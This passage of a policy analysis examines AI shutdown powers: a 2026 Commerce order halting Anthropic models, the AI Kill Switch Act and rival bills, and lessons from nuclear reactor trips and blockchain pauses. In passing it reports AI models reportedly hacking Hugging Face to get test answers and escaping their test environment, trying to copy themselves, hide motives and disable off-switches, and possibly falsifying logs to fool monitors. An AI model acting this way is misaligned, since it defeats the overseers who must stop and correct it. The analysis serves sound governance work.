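The order continued to influence the industry after it ended. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for new releases. OpenAI had already, at the government's request, restricted its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers in late June. A government that has ordered models offline once can influence companies by hinting that it might do so again, even if the original order had an expiry date. Rozenshtein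 concluded that Congress would have to set standards for such orders, and the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act later cited the episode.

### Would more checks have helped?

About half a dozen senior officials joined the calls with Amodei, including Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and any of them could have provided a second signature within minutes. But they served the same president and were reacting to the same warning, so they were not independent in the way the five-approver model assumes. A signature from the Defense Department, which was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, would have offered even less protection.

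A more useful second approver would have been able to test the claim, as CAISI could. Suppose the danger was as likely to be real as not, and that a technical check would have blocked an unjustified order half the time and never a justified one. The public went without Fable 5 for at least 434 hours. With D again the hourly harm from delaying a justified halt and W the hourly harm from a wrongful one, a check lasting 24 hours is worthwhile if

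0.5 × 24 × D < 0.5 × 0.5 × 434 × W,

which means that D is less than about nine times W. If the check took only an hour, it would be worthwhile up to a ratio of 217. One hour might have been enough to try the reported technique on a few other models, though not to assess everything Mythos could do.

A 72-hour expiry would have ended the order at 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June, after users had been without Fable 5 for about 67 hours. The expiry would have made little difference if Lutnick could renew the order alone, since he could have kept the models offline just as long by signing at least five renewals. If another body had to confirm the halt, it would have had evidence that was not available on Friday, including Moussouris's assessment and an open letter from more than 80 security experts. But only one of those three days was a working day, and Anthropic's technical staff were still meeting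 Commerce officials on Monday, so if the danger was real, Fable 5 could have come back online before anyone had fixed the problem.

Expiry also makes a slow check beforehand less valuable. With wrongful halts limited to 67 hours, the 24-hour check is worthwhile only if D is less than about 1.4 times W.

A duty to state reasons would have added the least delay, because Amazon had already written a report. Officials could have sent it to Anthropic privately, without publishing instructions for the jailbreak. They would also have had to explain how the order's scope followed from the danger. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected users. Suspected Chinese access might explain restrictions on Mythos, but not a ban on every foreigner using Fable. Anthropic would also have learned from written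 reasons what it needed to fix.

If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers would have had about a day to exploit it between Amazon's warning and the letter, and then another 4 hours and 38 minutes. Withdrawing the model would not have taken back any attack code they had already obtained. A few more minutes for a second signature would hardly have mattered, but a further 24-hour check would have nearly doubled the attackers' time.

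With delegated emergency authority, Cairncross could have suspended the model on Thursday night, most of a day before the actual order. The suspension would have required written reasons and expired after 72 hours, by Sunday night, unless a different body extended it. But the same authority would let a single official, acting on a phone call from one technology company, take a competitor's product offline for three days.

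## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival proposals

The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models with an export rule that Congress had not written for the purpose. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a power specifically for shutting down AI models. H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest AI companies to keep a working means of shutting down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The order would halt the model service through the company that runs it, and the bill gives the Secretary no new power over chip-makers, internet carriers or utilities.

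### Which companies and models the bill covers

To be covered by the bill, a company must operate a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, offer that system to others through an API or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per AI chip, $100 million would rent 10,000 chips for about seven months. The bill's conditions do not depend on who developed the model, so a cloud company that sells access to another company's model could qualify. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

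The revenue condition refers to revenue from "such technology", which could mean covered AI in general or the particular model. If it means the particular model, a new model would not be covered until the year after it had earned $500 million. Fable 5, for example, had earned nothing in 2025, because Anthropic released it three days before the June order. The Secretary could settle this by regulation, because the bill requires both definitions to be updated within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

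The bill would probably not apply to the rogue agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. The mid-sized firm running the agent is unlikely to earn $500 million from it, and the developer of the original model might well be covered but does not control the adapted version.

It also wouldn't help much with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect them, according to an article on his office's website, although they might later become part of an alert system. The bill does require the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies release their models' weights. But even if a new rule covered the developer of an open-weight model, an order to that developer would not stop the copies on other people's computers.

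### What counts as a covered incident

The Secretary can order a halt only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
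- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a context involving critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Some supporters describe a wider power than the bill grants. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), said the government could act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened. It mentions "credible risk" only in a list of graduated responses that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules for companies.

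The Secretary could still act before anyone is hurt, because only the second kind of incident requires harm. An agent that hides one action from its monitoring system has already caused a covered incident. But the Secretary could not act merely on a warning that a model might be dangerous in the wrong hands, which was the situation in June.

The threshold may be too low for concealment and loss of control. Semafor reported that AI models had already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable their off-switches. Some of this happened in controlled tests, which the bill excludes. But one minor case in ordinary use would seem to meet the threshold, and a Secretary who wanted to act against a large AI company could probably find one.

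The main legal limit would then be that the company's action must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. A minor concealment would hardly justify shutting down a model worldwide. This test does not, however, mention the harm the halt itself would do to hospitals and other users. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders.

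### Would it have applied to the two incidents its sponsors cite?

The bill does not clearly cover the July intrusion at Hugging Face or the danger from Anthropic's two models, though Lieu and Moran presented it as an answer to both.

None of the four kinds counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to Semafor, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking abilities. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models escaped. OpenAI could reply that the whole exercise was "other structured testing", a phrase the bill leaves undefined.

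Timing may explain the poor fit. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed the intrusion in the week the bill was introduced. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

In Anthropic's case, Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model. It was following a user's requests rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Counting this as a loss-of-control scenario stretches the definition, though lawyers might argue that a jailbroken model is disobeying its developer in a "high-stakes context".

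The bill also leaves the export rules as they are. A government that could not show that a covered incident had occurred, or did not want to report to Congress, could send another letter like Lutnick's. The bill would therefore give companies little protection against wrongful halts unless Congress also restricted the government's power under the export rules.

### One official decides, after consulting two others

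The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Homeland Security Department, and "in consultation with" the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither has to agree, so only one official's approval is required.

Consultation could still take as long as approval. Suppose each official takes 20 minutes on average to respond, as in the five-approver model, and the Secretary reaches a view first and then waits to hear from the other two. The order would take 50 minutes on average and would meet the 24-minute deadline only 19% of the time. If the Secretary could act without consulting anyone, the order would take 20 minutes on average and meet the deadline 70% of the time. A conference call would save much of this time, and the bill sets no minimum period for the other two to reply.

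Requiring the consent of either one of the two would be faster and safer than waiting for the advice of both. The average time would fall to 30 minutes. If each had an independent 5% chance of agreeing to an abusive order, about 90% of such orders would fail.

They would not be independent, though, because all three officials serve the same president, as the officials behind the June order did. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* said the bill's "catch" was that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power.

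The bill's reporting deadline could cause a much longer delay. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, which is 900 times the 24-minute deadline in the model. This would still be faster than in the Medicare breach, which the Australian authorities learned of after at least nine weeks, but a Secretary who hears of an incident two weeks late cannot stop it early. Companies could report sooner, and the government might learn of a problem from someone else, as it did from Amazon. A separate duty to send the most serious alerts to CISA within, say, an hour would make the emergency power far more useful.

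### What the company must do, and the penalties

On receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (logs of what the system did). It must also tell operators and users how the order affects them, as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. It must do all this "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no time limit in minutes or hours for the halt, although the order could include one.

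Investigators can use the saved logs to reconstruct the incident and check whether the halt was justified. If it was not, the company can restart the model from the saved weights. Those weights can still be stolen, so the company has to guard a halted model as carefully as a running one.

The Secretary must then verify the halt through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This checks whether the company obeyed, not whether the order was right. A report to Congress must cover the Secretary's determination, the actions ordered and the company concerned. But the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to publish it or to give the company written reasons. It also exempts from freedom of information requests the non-public information that companies submit. That protects trade secrets but would make orders harder for outsiders to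 judge.

A company that defies an emergency order faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The government must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty.

The maximum penalty of $20 million is nearly 15 times the average daily revenue from the model for a company that only just meets the revenue condition. A company that makes $50 billion a year from its models takes in about $137 million a day. The maximum penalty would be about 15% of that, so the company might find paying it cheaper than complying. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to compel the company to comply. The government would therefore still need a slow court process to force a determined company to comply.

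Under the bill, a technical defect that leads to a violation is not treated as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a covered company's switch failed as OpenAI's automatic stop did on 20 September, but during an emergency order, the company could probably avoid a penalty by repairing it within that period. The exemption encourages companies to admit faults, but the bill does not explicitly require them to test the switch in advance, when a fault would do less harm than in an emergency.

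### The timeline for challenging an order

Suppose the Secretary issues a wrongful order. The company's options run as follows.

- **Within 48 hours of the order:** the company may ask the Secretary to reconsider. The halt stays in force in the meantime.
- **Within five days of that request:** the Secretary must decide. If the Secretary does not answer, the bill treats the request as refused.
- **Within 60 days of the order:** the company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it.
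- **No date:** the order ends.

A company that used the full 48 hours could wait seven days for an answer from the same official who had signed the order. This is after-the-fact review in form only, because the official has a strong incentive to defend the original decision. The court is independent, but the bill gives it no deadline. Federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and nothing in the bill removes that power, so a company with strong evidence might get relief within days. But judges tend to be cautious about overruling the government on national security, especially when much of the evidence is secret.

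The rule on silence favours keeping the system off, the opposite of the default under confirmation. One argument for the rule is that a clear refusal stops the Secretary from leaving the company without an answer and gives it a final decision to take to court. But Congress could reverse the default with little loss of safety, because the Secretary could keep the halt in force with one signature if the danger were real.

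The bill sets no automatic expiry, no requirements for a company to meet to have an order lifted, and no limit on repeat orders. Anthropic had to negotiate to get the June directive lifted, and a company under H.R. 9917 could have to do the same.

Under the bill, only the company that receives the order, not its customers, can ask for reconsideration or seek review in the D.C. Circuit. In June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued while Anthropic negotiated with the department that regulated it. A company may accept a wrongful halt of one product to avoid antagonising a government that can halt its others, and its customers would then need another legal basis for a challenge.

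### The case for the bill

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out in the sponsors' announcement that no law currently guarantees that the developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu added that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for stopping a rogue model. Whatever its gaps, H.R. 9917 would improve on the June directive in this respect, because it names the responsible official, requires proportionality and specifies where the company can appeal.

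Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared the requirement to the brakes on a car, which make it safe to drive fast. He expects companies that can monitor and stop their agents to win customers from those that cannot. This may be true if the company controls the switch, but a government-controlled switch could drive foreign customers away, as the reaction to the June order suggested.

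The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence of support for the first half of the bill, but it does not show how many of those voters would want the Homeland Security Secretary to decide when to use the switch.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the idea altogether. It opens with an AI system that has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers. Although the article attributes such scenarios to science fiction, this one exposes a real weakness in H.R. 9917. A company that has lost control of its servers cannot obey the order, and the bill provides no second way to stop the system. This is an example of the neglect of execution that Colgan and colleagues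 criticise. A separate duty to keep the off-switch beyond the model's reach would solve part of the problem.

### Senator Kennedy's bill and Senator Paul's objections

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The developer would decide when to use it, as Kennedy explained in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

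This means the bill itself would not let a government use the switch against a company or a foreign country. It does nothing to stop a company from delaying a justified halt to protect its revenue. The bill would also have changed little in the cases described so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic could already shut down their own models. It would mainly affect a developer that had not built a reliable switch, or was tempted to save money by neglecting one.

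On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a full debate and a recorded vote. A single objection blocks such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could affect AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the software that analyses prescriptions. The next day he told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor without first hearing from the people who work in it, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* reported that he also warned that acting before Congress understood the technology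 could kill innovation.

H.R. 9917 partly addresses the point about scope. Few makers of medical software spend $100 million on computing power to develop a model, so most would not have to build a switch. But many of their products run on models from large developers, and a prescription tool would stop working if the government halted the model behind it. Paul's example is therefore a better argument for requiring backups than for having no switch. The bill already requires the Secretary to consider a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model as a response.

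Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay, and recent history gives that concern some support. WFMD noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, brought lawmakers and technology executives together three years earlier to plan AI legislation, and Congress had passed no limits on AI development since. Paul's objection to the procedure is still reasonable, because a hearing could improve the details that matter most, such as the definition of an advanced model.

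The bill had little chance even without Paul. Kennedy said there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for regulating AI. The day before the attempt, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no progress on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence or a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

### Kean's bill, S. 5417, California and Britain

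In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues listed four American proposals for AI kill switches: Lieu's bill, another House bill from Representative Tom Kean, Senate bill S. 5417, and a California executive order. They noted that some proposals would also let officials order the switch to be used. They identified S. 5417 only by number, so it could be Kennedy's bill or a separate one.

None of the three numbered or named bills on that list was described as law. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. H.R. 9917 therefore had about a month left to pass in early December, at the end of an election year.

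California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued his executive order on 18 September, two days after Paul blocked Kennedy's bill. The order's stated aims are to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so binding duties on private developers would probably require a state law. Eight weeks after the order was issued, Feldgoise and colleagues still counted it as a proposal.

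A California switch could affect the whole world because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. It would also let the state act if the federal government would not. But it would not check federal power unless the federal government needed California's consent, and if the state could halt a model independently, developers would face another source of wrongful halts.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from the argument that stopping AI in Britain would not stop more powerful systems built in the United States. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent a global catastrophe, but it is weaker for a system that is running in a British data centre or attacking British hospitals, where a local halt might contain some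 of the damage. Refusing the power also does not protect British users from wrongful halts, since the June order cut them off without any decision by their own government.

The table compares the two bills whose main terms are public with the June directive and with the two-stage rule from the five-approver model.

| Arrangement | Who orders a halt | Trigger | Approvals | Expiry | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
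| H.R. 9917 | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | No one else's; the Secretary consults two officials | None | The Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit; report to Congress |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Loss of control, as Kennedy described it | None from the government | Left to the developer | None reported |
| June 2026 directive | Commerce Secretary | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | No one else's | None | Licence application to the same department, or a lawsuit |
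| Two-stage rule | Any one of five approvers | The approver's judgement | Three of five to continue | 24 hours | The confirmation vote |

### Who, what and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warned that it was still dangerously unclear who would use the proposed switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

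H.R. 9917 and Kennedy's bill give definite but conflicting answers to the first question. They could be combined by requiring the developer to halt its own system first and letting the government step in only if the developer refused or failed to act within, say, an hour. A company acting in good faith would then keep control, and the government could act against one that delayed to protect its revenue. Waiting an hour would be dangerous if a system was spreading quickly, and the government would still need to know about the incident in time.

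The text is less clear about what an order would shut off. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software, hardware and tools that operate autonomously by using AI, so "such technology" might mean one model or every product built on it. The Secretary can choose a narrow action, such as suspending a single account, which would spare other users. But this would also let a government cut off a particular newspaper or campaign group after an incident that somebody else caused, and the bill gives the suspended customer no appeal of its own.

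Slowing a model down would be a milder first step. The sponsors' announcement says companies would have to be able to throttle their models, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating this. Companies must be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. A company could meet those four requirements and still be unable to run its model at a fifth of its normal speed while officials examined the evidence.

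The bill sets the same standard for justifying every halt, whether it lasts an hour or a year. A two-stage version could set a lower standard for a short halt than for a long one. Credible evidence of an imminent incident might justify 24 hours, and anything longer would need proof of an incident and confirmation by a body that the president does not control, such as a court. Under this version, the Secretary could have lawfully acted on Amazon's warning in June, but the halt would have ended on the evening of 13 June unless a judge had seen enough evidence to extend it. The bill would also need to limit repeat orders against the same model.

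## Nuclear reactors: automatic voting, one-person stops and reviewed restarts

At American nuclear plants, a single operator can order an emergency shutdown, known as a scram or trip, but the plant has to review what happened before it restarts the reactor. An automatic system can also trip the reactor without a human decision if enough of its sensors detect a problem. Either way, the trip stops the chain reaction in one reactor, and other power stations keep running.

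### Two sensors out of four

*Westinghouse RPS System Description* explains the reactor protection system in a common American design. Electric power holds 40 to 60 clusters of control rods out of the core. If the power stops, the rods drop in and shut down the reaction. For a quantity such as coolant pressure, the automatic trip works as follows:

1. Four sensors measure the pressure separately, and each feeds its own channel.
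2. A channel sends a trip signal when its reading passes a preset limit.
3. Two separate logic units, called trains, each count the signals. A train orders a trip if at least two of the four channels agree.
4. Each train opens its own circuit breaker, and either breaker alone cuts the power to the rods.

The plant therefore requires agreement about the evidence but not about carrying out the order. One working breaker is enough.

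Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of showing a false signal when nothing is wrong. If the channels fail independently, the calculation used earlier for five approvers gives these results for four channels.

| Channels that must agree | Chance of a needless trip | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
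| 3 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.000001% | 3.9% |

Requiring only one channel would shut the reactor down far too often, and requiring all four would let any single broken sensor block a trip. Under a two-of-four rule, two channels must give false signals to cause a needless trip, but three must fail to block a necessary one, so the more dangerous error is the rarer one. A three-of-four rule reverses those numbers. Two-of-four also works better during repairs, because if technicians take one channel out of service, two of the remaining three can still trip the reactor, whereas a three-of-four rule would need all three.

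Westinghouse plants use different voting thresholds for some signals. At very low power, one of two neutron detectors is enough to trip the reactor, and a needless trip at that stage loses little electricity. One of the signals that the turbine has stopped requires all four of its steam valves to be shut.

Electronic circuits count the votes in a small fraction of a second, and the rods fall within a few seconds. Several monitoring systems could likewise vote on whether to pause an AI job without adding noticeable delay. But they would have to differ from one another, because four copies of Anthropic's monitoring, for example, would mostly miss the same simulated attacks.

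### One operator can stop the reactor

Under US federal regulations (eCFR), every power reactor's operating licence requires a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running and a more senior one in the control room. These staffing conditions don't require the operator to ask permission before tripping the reactor. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, either of two manual switches can trip the reactor, according to the study guide *RPS/SSPS*.

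The eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* requires a plant to shut its reactor down if a safety limit is exceeded. The plant needs no outside approval to do this, but it must not restart the reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, authorises it.

One person's approval is also enough for the more drastic step of departing from the terms of a plant's licence in an emergency. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* identifies a licensed senior operator as the lowest rank that can approve this. The eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, part of a newer set of rules, allows such a departure only if it is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the licence is apparent.

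### The Salem failures of February 1983

On 22 February 1983, Salem's Unit 1 was running at 20% power after a refuelling outage. At 9:55 pm a routine switch between electrical supplies went wrong, and the unit lost the pump feeding water to its steam generators. A minute later the water in one generator was so low that the protection system signalled a trip, but both breakers stayed closed. The control-room supervisor had ordered a manual trip at about the same time, and it shut the reactor down 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal, according to a letter from the NRC (1983) to Senator Joseph Biden.

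The quick manual trip hid the failure of the automatic one. The plant's computer had recorded the time of each event, but the staff reviewing the printout checked only the order of events, not the time between them. The assistant general manager approved a restart on the afternoon of 23 February.

At 12:21 am on 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, low water triggered another automatic signal and both breakers failed again. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. They were unsure whether the alarm had been genuine and waited for technicians to check before declaring an official alert. The technicians found the fault in about two hours. Questions from the NRC the next day prompted another look at the first printout, which revealed the earlier failure.

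*Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes this as the first time a US commercial reactor failed to trip automatically on a valid signal. Nobody was hurt, and the reactor was undamaged.

### Why both breakers stuck

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage device was supposed to open the breaker when the current to the device stopped, while the shunt device opened it when the device received a current. The automatic system used only the undervoltage device, and friction had jammed that device's latch. The manual switch worked because it used both devices, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

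The undervoltage device resembles a lapsing chip licence because both are meant to stop the machine when a signal ends. At Salem, this supposedly safer design failed and the active command worked. A chip with a lapsing licence also depends on a part that detects when the licence has expired. A second switch triggered by a direct command would protect against a fault in that part, although the chip's holder could still block the command.

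The underlying cause was neglect. In 1974 Westinghouse, which made the breakers, issued a bulletin on lubricating them, but the plant's owner said it had never known of it. The NRC found that the breakers had received no preventive maintenance between their installation in 1976 and January 1983. When staff serviced them that month, they did not follow the bulletin, because the Westinghouse representative supervising the work did not know about it either. Someone had also wrongly classed the job as unrelated to safety.

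The breakers had the same design and the same poor maintenance, so their failures were not independent. The NRC's later risk analysis normally assumes that a given breaker fails in 0.15% of emergencies, and that when one fails, the other has a 19% chance of failing too. At those rates, both would fail about once in 3,500 emergencies. If their failures were independent, both would fail about once in 440,000.

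The same analysis gave a one-in-ten chance that the operators would not trip the reactor by hand. It estimated a combined 0.46% chance that the two events would have damaged the core. That estimate may be too high for Salem, because the analysis used a model that may have overstated how much cooling and pressure relief the reactor needed at such low power.

At full power, the operators could have had very little time to stop the reactor. The NRC considered a complete loss of the water supply soon after refuelling, in which neither the reactor nor the turbine tripped automatically. A manual reactor trip within 30 seconds would have prevented any serious rise in pressure. A trip after about a minute and a half would have done little to lower the peak pressure, which could have deformed valves needed for emergency cooling. Tripping the turbine by hand would also have helped. If the control-room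 switches had failed, an operator could have tripped the reactor at the breakers two floors below, but just walking there took about a minute.

Remote approvers would have been almost useless against such a deadline. With the response times in the five-approver model, one signature would arrive within 90 seconds 31% of the time, and three signatures only 0.3% of the time. An automatic system or somebody already watching the controls has to make the decision.

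### The review before a restart

In July 1983 the Commission sent all nuclear plants a list of changes, Generic Letter 83-28. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), the text of that letter, covers four areas:

- a post-trip review, so that the plant fully understands why the reactor shut down and how its safety equipment responded before starting it again;
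- correct classification of safety equipment, and complete information from its suppliers;
- tests after maintenance;
- a more reliable trip system, including automatic use of the shunt device that had worked at Salem.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* gives the guidelines the regulator used to judge each plant's review. A team has to establish the cause and sequence of the trip, check that the main safety systems responded within their limits, and confirm that the plant has dealt with the cause. It also has to look for new safety concerns, such as a fault that happens more often than expected. If the trip fails any of these criteria, the plant's review committee or a similar group makes an independent assessment.

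Two people must agree to the restart: a team leader who holds or has held a senior operator's licence, and an engineer trained to analyse such events. Either can block it, but only until the committee has reviewed the trip. A four-of-five restart rule for AI hardware would not limit vetoes in this way. At Salem, the operations manager makes the final decision, and a separate department reviews every trip.

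AI companies could adopt the same checks. After each halt, a reviewer would establish whether the danger was real, whether every automatic stop worked, and how many seconds each step took. Halts that went well should be reviewed too. On 22 February, the staff missed the evidence that the reactor's automatic trip was broken because the reactor had stopped safely.

An advisory committee to the NRC asked how adding a different trip mechanism would solve a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. The added mechanism probably would not improve management, but it would have opened the breakers automatically on both nights, because the shunt devices worked each time. A badly run plant could still neglect both devices, so plants also needed the maintenance and testing rules.

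Outside review took much longer than the plant's own. The safety evaluation that supported Salem's restart is dated 28 April, 62 days after the second failure. The Commission accepted it and proposed an $850,000 penalty. *Fission Stories #106*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the fine the largest up to that time. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, was not convinced that anyone had found and fixed the underlying causes. He objected that the documents supporting the restart left out some of the most important safety violations, which appeared only in the later enforcement papers.

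### What it costs to be ready to stop

Trips are now fairly rare. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a trade website, counts 774 in the United States since 2011, including 14 so far in 2026. That is about 51 a year through 2025. The NRC (2026) oversees 95 reactors, one of which had not yet restarted after a long closure, so each reactor trips roughly once every two years. In its 1983 calculations, the NRC assumed about ten demands for a trip each year.

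Operators started 314 of the 774 trips, or 41%. Strict restart rules have evidently not stopped operators from using their authority, although the figures don't measure how often someone hesitated too long.

A reactor is off line for about two days after a trip, according to *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, a report for the US Department of Energy (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012). NukeWorker reports that reactors took an average of 11 days to return to full power over the past five years. That average includes time at partial power and, presumably, long repairs that some plants would have needed anyway.

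A reactor that trips once every two years and is off line for two days each time loses an average of one day's output a year, or about 0.3% of what it could generate. If it produced nothing for the full 11 days, it would lose five and a half days' output a year, or about 1.5%. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose about $1.9 million in sales over two days off line and $10.6 million over 11 days without any output.

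Most of this is not due to false alarms, because many trips respond to real faults. Quinn and colleagues found 383 trips between January 2007 and July 2012 and identified 96 that a better system or process might have prevented. The protection system itself caused 16 of those 96. In eight of the 16, technicians had set one channel to its tripped position for a test when a component failed elsewhere. The test had already supplied one of the two votes needed for a trip, so a single fault was enough to trip the reactor.

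Testing less often would prevent some of these trips, but faults would stay hidden for longer. In *Issue 112 Westinghouse RPS Surveillance Frequencies and Out Service Times*, the NRC considered such a proposal and expected fewer accidental trips but a slightly less dependable trip system. It expected the risk of a core melt to rise for failed trips and fall for accidental ones. Even a needless halt can be dangerous, because it disturbs a machine that was running normally.

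### How far the comparison holds for AI

Engineers design a reactor to be safe once the control rods are inserted, as long as the plant keeps cooling the fuel. A shutdown might cost the power company $2 million, but the rest of the grid can usually replace the lost electricity. A hospital that relies on one AI model may have no backup, so patients could die if the model is halted. AI operators could reduce this risk by arranging backup models and manual procedures in advance.

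The grid can replace one reactor more easily than many at once. Quinn and colleagues wanted reactors to keep running through grid faults, partly to stop a small disturbance from growing into a collapse like the one in 2003. If the signal to every chip of one make lapsed, the effect would be more like tripping a whole fleet of reactors. The limited disruption from tripping one reactor therefore supports quick halts of single jobs or sites, but it is weak evidence of how disruptive it would be to halt all of a country's AI chips.

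The sensors that measure a reactor's pressure, temperature and water level can break, but the reactor does not deceive them. An AI system might falsify its logs or behave well while watched, and several monitors could then agree on the wrong answer. Two-of-four voting is therefore most useful for facts the system cannot easily disguise. OpenAI's automatic stop for a model that reaches the internet is the closest equivalent to a reactor's pressure limit. Separate network devices could vote on whether a connection exists.

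The greatest difference is how much power the switch gives one person over others. A reactor operator works for the company that loses money when the reactor shuts down, and cannot shut down a rival's plant. One-person authority is therefore fairly safe at a reactor, as it is inside an AI company, but this does not justify giving one government official a switch over every company.

US nuclear law limits the government's powers more than the operator's. Under the eCFR, the Commission can suspend a licence for cause, following set procedures. It can take control of a plant only in a war or national emergency that Congress has declared. The Commerce Secretary did not need such a declaration to issue the June order against Anthropic.

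Reactor restart rules also need changes before they are applied to AI. If a government had to authorise every restart of an AI system, it could keep a company offline by withholding consent, even if the company had ordered the halt itself. A reactor needs the Commission's authorisation to restart only in serious cases, such as a breach of a safety limit in its licence, and plants handle most other trips through their own reviews. An AI law could make the same division, requiring outside approval only after an incident that reached a measurable limit set in advance. It would also need a deadline for the regulator's answer, because a company that expected to wait months for permission to restart might delay a halt it knew was justified.

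## Blockchain pauses controlled by several key holders

Groups of key holders already use shared keys to stop financial software, but nobody has built an AI chip that a group of approvers can switch off this way. The software consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep and update together. A smart contract holds money or other assets and pays them out by fixed rules, without a bank approving each payment. Its authors often cannot change it after release.

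A thief who finds an error in a contract's rules can empty the contract, sometimes in one transaction, and nobody can simply cancel the payment. Many developers therefore include a pause function, which makes the contract refuse some or all requests until someone unpauses it. The rest of the blockchain keeps working during the pause.

If one party controlled the pause function, it could hold users' money hostage, so projects often assign the function to a multisig, a contract that lists n keys and passes on an order only when at least m of them have signed it. Unlike a threshold signature, a multisig keeps the signatures separate, so anyone can see which keys signed.

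### Arbitrum's Security Council

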